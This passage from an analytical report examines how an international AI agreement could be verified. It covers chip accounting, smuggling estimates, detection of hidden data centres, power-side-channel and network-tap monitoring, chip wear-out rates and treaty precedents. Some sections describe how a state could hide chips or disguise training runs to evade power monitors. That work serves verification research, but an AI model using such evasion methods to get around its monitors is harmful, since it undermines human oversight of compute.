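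In May 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from spent reactor fuel on a single occasion in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory and analysed the dust. Chemical separation removes americium from plutonium, and one form of plutonium then decays into new americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

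This proved the declaration wrong, but the missing plutonium could have weighed grams or kilograms. The best remaining evidence was probably at two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused to open them and then gave notice of withdrawal. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that made its past plutonium production much harder to reconstruct. American intelligence could say only that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

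Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 sites. By January 2016 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, had confirmed that everything Syria declared was destroyed. But it had also found traces of nerve agents that did not match the declaration, which Syria kept amending. In April 2017 a sarin bomb killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian air force responsible. After ten years of questions, the inspectors had still not resolved 19 of the 26 issues they had formally raised.

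Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors in. The OPCW said in 2025 that it had information on more than 100 further locations that might have been part of the programme, about four times the number Assad had declared. Its teams visited some of them that year, took samples, collected thousands of documents and interviewed people who had worked there. Some of the 100 may turn out to be empty or irrelevant. But inspectors had worked in Syria for over a decade and gained access to these places only after the government changed.

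Inspecting chips would be more like the South African case than the North Korean one, because inspectors would depend on records. A training run leaves no dust for them to test, and once the chips are gone, the remaining power cables and cooling pipes could have served any computers.

### An accounting sum for chips

The records can be combined in one sum:

chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared = chips unaccounted for

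Nuclear accountants call the gap between recorded and measured stocks "material unaccounted for", and it is almost never zero. A large reprocessing plant may extract eight tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel, so a 1% measuring error comes to 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to account for because they can be counted instead of weighed. Errors in the count come from missing or dishonest records.

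Counting chips would ideally begin in the factory. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggests monitoring the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, and then packaging, testing and server assembly. It notes that most AI chips are made with versions of a single process at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and that probably only two or three plants support it. TSMC knows how many silicon wafers it has processed. About 60 H100 processors fit on a wafer, but some are defective. If inspectors estimated the number of working chips from the wafer count and assumed that 80% worked when 84% did, they would miss one in every 21.

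Counting chips at packaging, when a factory joins the processor to its memory, is more accurate because most faulty processors have been discarded by then. Memory sales provide a cross-check. An H100 uses five working stacks of memory, so the number of stacks sold limits how many H100s anyone could have built. That limit is less tight if companies have stockpiled stacks, as Huawei did before the 2024 controls.

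Outsiders have to estimate the number of chips from sales. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. It uses company comments to divide this revenue among chip types, since Nvidia does not consistently publish the split, and then divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the count will be about 9% too low. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category. This had inflated its total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is more than xAI was using at the time.

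Inspectors would need a separate total for each chip model, because a combined total in H100-equivalents can hide large numbers of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before April 2025, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running trained models.

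Of all the categories in the count, destroyed chips have the worst records, because until now nobody has had a reason to record them. If 5% of chips fail each year, about 600,000 H100-equivalents failed in 2025. A state that wanted to hide chips could claim that twice as many had failed. Requiring proof of destruction for every chip would prevent that, but honest owners have no proof for chips they threw away before the agreement.

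Random checks can keep the error in the count of declared chips small. Some error will remain, because a chip in transit may be on two registers or on neither.

The sum works for the whole world, but a treaty needs one for each country, with imports added and exports subtracted. Comparing the customs records of two trading partners can reveal discrepancies. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although customs categories for servers also cover machines without AI chips.

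Ownership records narrow the search further. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper estimates that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving on the order of a million, which it treats as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit holds only if known owners declare all their chips. A company with 500,000 chips could leave 20,000 off the register, and a government might order it to.

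Sales records also let inspectors test completeness much as they test correctness. They could draw 300 invoices at random, trace the chips on each, and check whether those chips are on the register. If the chips from 15 invoices were missing, about 5% of all chips sold would probably be missing too. This works for every chip that left the factory with an invoice, even if the invoice names the wrong customer, because an untraceable chip is itself a finding.

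### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggling is the largest known gap in the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legal channels, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales this up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle.

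The first method relies mostly on two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, around 141,000 H100-equivalents, through a front company. The other applies the accounting sum to a single company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The 50,000 missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

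The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's middle assumption is 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion, with a range of 10% to 80%. On its own, this method gives about 530,000. The grey-market method gives about 700,000, but much of that comes from a few assumptions about very large sellers. Weak enforcement is one reason for the uncertainty. The US export-control bureau's enforcement budget has fallen in real terms while its duties have grown, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank.

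Other estimates overlap with this one. According to Epoch AI's comparison, CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) were smuggled in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) through 2025. This overlap offers only limited reassurance, because the ChinaTalk figure builds on the CNAS one and Epoch AI's grey-market method closely follows CNAS's. Scher and colleagues say that smugglers have likely brought in 100,000 to 1 million H100s, but they show no calculation.

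Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. With smuggled chips included, a complete Chinese register could total anywhere from 1.45 million to 2.76 million. The width of that range matters more to an inspector than its midpoint, because China could leave out a million H100-equivalents and still report a total that American analysts found plausible. ChinaTalk's range for legal purchases from foreign suppliers is much narrower, at 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the doubt about China's total therefore comes from smuggling, and a full search of Nvidia's and its distributors' records would reduce it more than better satellites would.

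### How much a 1% error could hide

If the worldwide total were accurate to 1%, which is better than any public estimate, the error on the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 200,000. The table shows what a cheating state could do with some or all of those 200,000, assuming that each performs 10^15 operations per second at peak, runs continuously at half that speed, and draws about one kilowatt including cooling.

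| Hidden H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200 megawatts | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 20,000 | 20 megawatts | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 2,000 | 2 megawatts | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 200 | 0.2 megawatts | 116 days | 32 years |

If more than 50 million chips have been sold by the end of 2026, a 1% error in the count would be over 500,000 chips, which could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days.

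About 63 H100s running at half speed can complete 10^24 FLOP in a year. To rule out a hidden run of that size from the sum alone, inspectors would have to account for all but about 63 of 20 million chips, an error of 0.0003%. Ruling out a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year would take an error below about 6,300 chips, or 0.03%. Inspectors might achieve the second target for new chips, which they could follow from the factory. Neither target seems achievable for existing chips, after several years of resale, breakdowns and smuggling.

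Most of the 200,000, however, would be double counts, dead chips and servers in university basements rather than chips in a secret data centre. Even a state that held them all would have trouble using them together. The largest site in the table needs as much electricity as a small city. To train one model at a site that size, the state would also need thousands of fast switches and cables, and suppliers keep records of those. Smuggled stocks mix several generations of chips, which slows a shared training run to the speed of the slowest chips unless engineers divide the work carefully.

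These obstacles are serious for a training run of 10^26 FLOP but fairly minor for one of 10^24. Two thousand H100s fill 250 standard servers, which a competent team could network in an ordinary industrial building.

### Finding hidden sites

Other methods look for the site instead of counting chips. How well they work depends mainly on how much heat the site gives off and how many people know about it. The table combines ratings by Scher and colleagues with the analysis in *How to Catch a GPU*.

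| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside | What can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Substations, transmission lines, large cooling plant | Satellites and power records, then inspection |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | Satellites, sales records, inspection, interviews |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Sales records, interviews, inspection of suspect sites |
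| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | Tips, black-market monitoring, inspection after a tip |
| 16 | under 20 kilowatts | Nothing | Voluntary reporting, payment, luck |

**Satellite images** can reveal data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits in a building of 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers on a small building stands out. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a supermarket. Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four that were smaller.

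Infrared images can also show whether a site is running. Images taken by the company SatVu showed which transformers and rooftop chillers were working at a large cryptocurrency mine in Texas, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. But a cryptocurrency mine and an AI data centre look much the same in infrared, so inspectors would have to go inside to tell them apart.

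**Power records** have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues rate them very useful to foreign inspectors for sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful. A steady load of 10 megawatts shows up in a utility's accounts, but so do paper mills, chip factories and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. The two views are compatible if inspectors may visit every site that draws more than 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres do, which is probably an undercount, and a few thousand visits worldwide would be manageable. With a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, the candidates would include millions of ordinary businesses.

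These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. A state could put chips inside a steelworks or a military base, or underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents could not be ruled out with full confidence, though hiding that many would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a higher threshold than the MIRI draft, although Aaron Scher worked on both. It suggests that searching for data centres may be effective above 50,000 chips, but warns against relying mainly on searches to support an agreement, because chips are too easy to hide among other computers. It prefers tracking each chip from the factory onwards, but this does not help with chips that left the factory years ago.

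Public searches have come nowhere near these limits. Epoch AI's tracker of large data centres locates about 15% of the world's AI computing power. An older dataset of chip clusters covered less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for China, and Epoch AI says its coverage of Chinese companies is particularly poor. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that sites under 100 megawatts attract less reporting and could add up to a significant share. Intelligence agencies can presumably find much more, but they don't publish how much.

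**Inspections** reliably show whether a suspected site is a data centre, because the inside of one is easy to recognise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that inspectors should check declared sites for hidden rooms, and that suppliers of data-centre equipment could reveal undeclared sites. Getting access is harder. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, but none has done so in almost 30 years. An AI agreement would do better to make inspections routine, with a yearly quota that each side uses up whether or not it suspects anything.

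People are the only source of information that covers even small sites. Building and running a data centre involves electricians, cooling technicians, hardware vendors and researchers, any of whom may reveal its existence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and financial intelligence to detect chip rentals or unusual hiring. It also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers of computing power or as recruiters for a secret project.

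Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because states would sign such an agreement only amid widespread fear of AI. Whistleblowing seems plausible at a company in California, but a technician at a Chinese military site would risk a long prison sentence or worse, and so might an American with a security clearance. A few dozen people chosen for their discretion could also run a project with 2,000 chips.

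### Sacks's claim that China cannot be checked

A week before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, told Fox News that it would be impossible to verify whether China kept any AI commitment, whereas Soviet commitments in the Cold War could be verified. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify."

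This was nearly true in September 2026. No inspector had access to a Chinese data centre, no register existed, and American estimates of the number of smuggled chips differed by a factor of five or more. Sacks is also right that some commitments can't be verified under any conditions. Nobody could confirm that China had stopped a few dozen researchers from improving algorithms, or that no group of 100 chips was running somewhere in Guangdong.

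Some commitments can still be checked. Without China's permission, the United States could probably detect a new Chinese site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI has already estimated the size of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. With inspectors in declared data centres and access to sales records, the United States could make a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP slow and risky, though it could not guarantee that China kept to the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to check several kinds of AI agreement, but expects severe political barriers to checking others, such as detailed rules on AI in mobile weapons.

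The Cold War comparison also weakens Sacks's argument. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads, which they couldn't. Inspectors came only with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Negotiators limited what they could check, and an AI agreement could start the same way, with a limit on very large sites.

China would have at least as much reason for doubt. China has about 10% of the world's stock, and a 1% error in counting it would be roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents. A 1% error in counting the American stock would be more than 140,000, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 17 days. The Associated Press quotes a social media account linked to Chinese state media as arguing that serious talks had to wait until the United States showed that safety rules bound its own companies.

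### Amnesty and late finds

Some chips will turn up after the deadline however thorough the search is, and the rules for them affect how many turn up. An owner who missed the deadline by a week should face a lighter penalty than one who secretly moved chips, or he will keep quiet. Australia used an amnesty in 1996 and 1997, when it banned most semi-automatic rifles and bought back about 650,000 guns at market value. Owners who handed in guns did not have to explain themselves. Officials never learned how many banned guns remained, because nobody had counted them beforehand.

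An amnesty for chips could last until the end of the second year, when the smallest covered clusters should be on the register under the MIRI draft. It would apply only to owners who come forward before an inspector or police officer asks. It would also have to cover distributors of smuggled chips in places like Singapore, Malaysia and the United States, since selling the chips is not illegal within China. The amnesty should cover possession but not forbidden training runs. Otherwise a state could use hidden chips for forbidden training for 23 months, then declare them in the last month without penalty.

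After the amnesty, the penalty has to make up for the low chance of being caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, applies the idea, from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, that a cheater who wants to stay hidden is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If an owner has 100 undeclared H100s, worth about $3.1 million in 2025, and hiding them is worth that much to him, the penalty has to exceed $12 million at a 25% chance of detection, which is Epoch AI's middle guess for smuggling. At 10% it has to exceed $31 million, which would bankrupt most small owners. A buy-back is cheaper because it reduces the gain from hiding to almost nothing.

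A government that finds chips hidden by private owners and reports them itself should face no penalty. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new authorities declared several hundred mustard gas shells that his government had concealed, and the OPCW added them to the list for destruction. If the OPCW had punished the new government, other governments that found old stockpiles would have been more likely to hide them.

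Inspectors may also find a site that the government had hidden. The MIRI draft's responses, from sanctions and visa bans up to sabotage or attack, apply to activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Under a strict reading, a warehouse of idle, unregistered chips would breach the duty to declare but trigger none of these responses. Drafters could add smaller penalties that take effect automatically, such as a halt to chip deliveries or a doubled inspection quota until the state explains the site. Automatic penalties matter most for the United States and China, because both have vetoes in the council.

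## Monitoring old chips until they wear out

Once a state has declared its chips, an agreement could let the chips keep running while inspectors monitor them. Owners would not replace chips that fail, or would replace them only with chips built to be monitored. This is cheaper than destroying working hardware, and people would keep the services that run on it. It is safe only if inspectors can tell what the old chips are doing, and the phase-out takes as long as the chips last.

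Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, parties accept continuous on-site checks of all chip use in declared clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first have to be on site all the time, and that chips they can't monitor well enough would stay off until better tools exist. They compare this to American nuclear power plants, which each have two resident government inspectors.

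### What inspectors can add to an old chip

Most monitoring would use equipment attached to the chips, the servers or the building, because today's AI chips were not designed to report to foreign inspectors.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone has opened a server or removed chips | What the chips are computing |
| Power measurement | Whether a chip is idle, running a model or training one | Training that the operator has disguised well |
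| Network taps at the edge of a site | Data that enters or leaves | Work that stays inside |
| Network taps between servers | Data that the chips exchange | Encrypted traffic, unless the operator shares the key |
| Firmware updates and location checks | Where a cooperating chip is, and perhaps what it runs | Chips whose owners refuse or break the update |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the operator really did that work | Work that the operator never declared |

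Cameras and seals on servers would keep the register accurate between visits. Both are available now, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities.

Power measurement has had the most recent trials. In training, a chip processes some data, works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, and then changes the weights. A chip that only runs a finished model skips the last two steps, so it draws current in a different pattern. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings, their software distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

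The researchers then disguised the training in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small weight updates into ordinary use of the model, and the software caught it only 48 to 88% of the time. Detection rose to at least 98% after they added a rule based on the brief dip in power when weights change. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

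*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learned what permitted work looks like on one H200 and flagged everything else, so it didn't need to guess in advance how training might be disguised. It caught all 188 stretches of training hidden within permitted work, typically three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It could fail without warning if the operator secretly trained while inspectors made the reference recording of permitted work, so inspectors would have to control the chip's software during that recording.

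Each trial used a single chip. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours of chip time, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could ignore alarms that don't appear on many chips at once, but neither trial tested this. Monitoring every chip would also require making and installing millions of probes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using one probe per server rack, which would be cheaper but less accurate.

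Network taps copy the data that passes through a cable. According to nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a tap on a site's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre. For a site with 100,000 H100s, whose chips alone cost about $3.1 billion in 2025, that is around $300,000. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such a device, which would record short codes computed from all the data that enters or leaves. Inspectors could later check the operator's files against the codes without having read the data.

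A tap at the edge would not stop a secret training run, but it would make the trained model harder to get out. Staff could still carry the model out on a drive or use it inside the building. Taps between servers would monitor the training itself, but they have to handle far more data, and the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

Inspectors could also require an update to a chip's firmware, its basic built-in software, to make the chip report its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a signed request within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the computer that sent it. The check works only if the chip holds a secret key that its owner can't copy to another machine. Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline the update, and doubt that current chips would withstand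 a determined government. They suggest bundling the update with essential security patches, which would mostly work on private owners.

Some newer chips already have security features that could help. The UK AI Security Institute used one of them in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that lets a tester run checks on a model without seeing its weights. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, skilled attackers could probably break the current versions, and manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in finished hardware. Replacing even four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion.

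### Checking that the declared work adds up

An operator can also declare what its chips did and let inspectors check a sample. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps to record evidence that the operator can't alter later. Inspectors would then pick random pieces of the work and run them again in a sealed facility with no outside connection. If the results match, the operator probably did that work.

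This doesn't show that the operator did nothing else. To check that, inspectors have to estimate the chips' total computing from power readings and subtract the declared work. If they can do this to within 1% at a site with 100,000 H100s, the error equals the work of 1,000 chips, which could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days at half speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that outside measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. The MIRI draft's ceiling is too low for that, at least at the largest sites.

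Slowing the connections between servers would help, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than running a model does. The MIRI draft lets its technical body limit link speeds. A site with slow links would behave like thousands of separate eight-chip servers, and one such server would need about eight years for a run of 10^24 FLOP if its chips also ran at half speed. The largest models need several servers even to run, so they would become slower or more expensive to use. Better methods for training over slow links would weaken the limit, which is one reason the draft bans research on such methods.

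### How long retrofits take

Most published estimates range from one to five years, but few are independent, and many come from *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024). Scher and colleagues cite that report's estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that would hold up against a capable state that feared getting caught. Less secure versions could be ready within months. New chips with the feature would take about four more years to spread, but Scher and colleagues think retrofitting old ones could take one to two years if inspectors already knew where they were.

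According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, most verification methods need years of research before anyone could use them, and work on some, such as tracking existing chips, has to start early. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also uses Aarne's figures to estimate 1.5 to 4 years of development followed by about four years of deployment. Harack expects that checks on data centres could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort, which would include building a data centre that both sides trust.

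The quickest retrofits use parts that servers already have. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests plugging a monitoring processor into an unused slot, or replacing the server's network card with one that also monitors. An owner could detach either device more easily than anything built into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes studying whether small processors already inside the chips could do the monitoring after a firmware update, which would need no new hardware.

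An agreement that took effect before these tools were ready would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, slow links and rough power readings for its first years. It could also keep the largest sites switched off in the meantime. That would be safer, but those sites do most of the useful work that the middle course is meant to preserve.

### How long chips last

Nobody has published a good figure for how many AI chips fail permanently each year, but large operators publish how often their training runs stop. In Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta blamed faulty chips for 148 stops and the chips' memory for another 72. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled a chip, the yearly loss would be 9%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 chips that ran for 56.6 hours between failures at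 its best, which comes to about 5% a year on the same assumption.

Both figures probably overstate permanent loss, because technicians fix many faults with a restart or a new part. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research computer that uses several generations of Nvidia chips. It projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to work around failures. That range reflects chips out of service at a given moment, many of which will return to use.

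In their 2025 accounts, Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of a server over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon cut its period from six years to five for some equipment that year, citing the pace of change in AI. These periods reflect how long a company expects a server to be worth using. Owners normally retire old chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and that reason would disappear if an agreement stopped the supply of newer ones.

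Chips can physically last much longer than five years. Microsoft rented out Nvidia's K80, released in 2014, until 2023. Google's Amin Vahdat said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran for nearly seven years on 18,688 Nvidia chips, although engineers had to rework the chip assemblies three times. Today's chips run hotter and may wear out sooner. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that H100s have memory errors more than three times as often as Nvidia's previous generation.

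### How fast the stock would shrink

If a constant share of chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N0(1 − a)^t

where N0 is the number at the start and a is the share lost each year. At a loss of 5% a year, 0.95^5 = 0.77, so 77% remain after five years. The time for the stock to halve is ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − a), or 13.5 years at 5%. The last column of the table starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and gives the time until only 100,000 are left, as many as one large site holds.

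| Yearly loss | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time to halve | Time until 100,000 are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 34 years | about 260 years |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 years | 103 years |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 6.6 years | 50 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years | 24 years |

The real decline would be less smooth, because hardware often fails more when it is new and when it is old than in between. If the loss rate rises with age, the later figures in the table are too long. Even so, wear alone would not remove the world's chips within the first decade of an agreement unless they failed much faster than the published data suggest.

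Repair slows the decline further. If technicians return a share r of failed chips to service, the yearly loss falls from a to a(1 − r). Suppose 10% of chips fail each year and technicians can build one working board from the parts of two dead ones. The yearly loss is then 5%, and the halving time rises from 6.6 years to 13.5. At an 80% repair rate, the halving time would be 34 years. Owners could also run chips cooler and slower to make them last longer.

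This is why the MIRI draft forbids owners from salvaging parts from broken chips without permission. An agreement that allowed repairs would have to define when a repaired chip becomes a new one. Replacing a fan or power converter is plainly maintenance, but soldering a new processor and memory onto an old board makes a new chip with an old serial number. A sensible rule would therefore count any board with a new processor as new.

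Better algorithms could more than offset the loss of chips. If the computing needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, each remaining chip becomes 2.8 times as useful every year. Even if 10% of the chips were lost each year, the effective training capacity of the stock would still grow about 2.5-fold annually. Waiting for chips to wear out therefore works only if the agreement also slows algorithmic research, as the MIRI draft tries to do.

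### Replacement rules for warships and refrigerants

The MIRI draft lets its council cap yearly chip production at a level that allows owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. It doesn't specify which chips qualify for replacement or what happens to the old ones. Two earlier treaties include detailed replacement rules.

The Washington Naval Treaty capped each navy's total battleship tonnage, rather than its number of ships, and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building a battleship for ten years. After that, a navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion, and could begin building the new one three years before that. It had to tell the other parties which ship it was replacing. It also had to start disabling the old ship by the day the new one was finished, and complete the work within six months. A navy that lost a ship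 by accident could replace it at once.

The treaty also restricted upgrades. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship, but most could not change the main guns or side armour. The treaty did not restrict engines, and in the 1930s Japan gave its old Kongō-class battlecruisers new machinery and longer hulls, which made them among the fastest large warships afloat. Britain and the United States argued over whether the treaty let the Americans raise the angle of their guns to shoot further.

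Most of these rules would carry over to chips. Drafters would set the ceiling in H100-equivalents rather than chip counts. An owner would switch off the old chip before starting the new one, and any new chip would have monitoring built in. Drafters would also need a rule on upgrades that covers more than the processor, because faster links between old servers could turn a site that only runs models into one that trains them. The simplest version would forbid any change to an old cluster except repairing it or adding monitoring equipment.

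The Montreal Protocol limits production and trade, but it doesn't require anyone to give up a working refrigerator. Rich countries stopped making CFCs, the most harmful group of refrigerants, by 1996, apart from a few exempted uses. Owners could keep their old cars and air conditioners and refill them from stockpiles or with recycled CFCs, which don't count against the limits. For the next group, HCFCs, rich countries may use 0.5% of their baseline amount until 2030, mainly to service equipment that existed on 1 January 2020.

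The rule spared owners a large expense, but it also kept up demand for the banned chemicals. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought new CFCs into the United States, often labelled as recycled. An agreement that allowed old chip parts to circulate would face the same problem, with new chips labelled as refurbished. Inspectors would have an easier job than customs officers did in the 1990s because chips, unlike gases, usually have serial numbers.

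### Can drafters ignore old chips?

Some plans for AI agreements would build monitoring only into new chips. Their supporters could argue that tracking down old chips is wasted effort, because production is growing so fast that new chips will soon make up nearly all of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

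The table tests both claims, assuming 50 million H100-equivalents on the cut-off date and a loss of 10% a year. In the growth case, the world's stock keeps rising 2.6-fold a year, which probably can't last long.

| Years after cut-off | Old chips still working | Old share if production keeps growing | Old share if new chips only replace failures | Old share if production stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
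| 1 | 45 million | 35% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 40.5 million | 12% | 81% | 100% |
| 3 | 36.5 million | 4% | 73% | 100% |

The argument for ignoring old chips holds only if the total stock of chips keeps growing. If production stops, old chips are all anyone has. If new chips only replace failures, old chips still make up most of the stock for more than six years. An agreement strict enough to limit production would therefore have to monitor old chips.

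If chip production keeps growing, old chips matter little for some purposes. After three years, a state that openly abandoned the agreement and used every chip it had would get only about 4% more computing power from its old chips, and other governments would worry far more about its new ones. Old chips would also matter less under a training limit that rose each year with the industry's computing power, because a fixed stock would fall increasingly far behind the limit.

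Growth in the monitored stock would not slow secret cheating under a fixed limit. Suppose a state hid 500,000 chips at the start, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 4.6 days at half speed. Three years later about 365,000 would still work, and the same run would take 6.3 days. Growth in the monitored stock could even make the hidden chips harder to find, because inspectors would have hundreds of millions of others to account for.

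Delaying the agreement doesn't solve the problem either. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, about three-fifths of the chips on any cut-off date are less than a year old. An agreement that began in 2029 could safely monitor chips from 2025 less closely, but it would start with a much larger stock of nearly new ones.

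## Destroying or disabling chips

Old chips would take decades to wear out. To remove them sooner, an agreement would have to require states to destroy them or disable them in a way that is hard to undo. No treaty has yet done this for computer hardware. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of weapons, following detailed rules on what to destroy first and what inspectors could watch.

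### The chemical weapons timetable

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* (text published by the OPCW, its inspectorate) took effect in April 1997 and divides chemical weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents and mustard gas. Category 2 covers other toxic chemicals, and Category 3 covers empty shells and the equipment for using them. States had five years to destroy everything in Categories 2 and 3, in equal yearly amounts. They had ten years for Category 1, with a slow start that left time to build destruction plants.

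| Deadline | Years after entry into force | Category 1 weapons destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | 2 | None, but the first plant has passed its tests |
| April 2000 | 3 | 1% |
| April 2002 | 5 | 20% |
| April 2004 | 7 | 45% |
| April 2007 | 10 | All |

The drafters wanted to protect every state's security during destruction, build confidence early and let states learn the work as they went. Every state had to destroy the same share of its arsenal by the same date, so the gap in tonnes between large and small arsenals would shrink at each step. A state that fell behind could ask for more time, but no extension could run past April 2012, 15 years after the treaty took effect.

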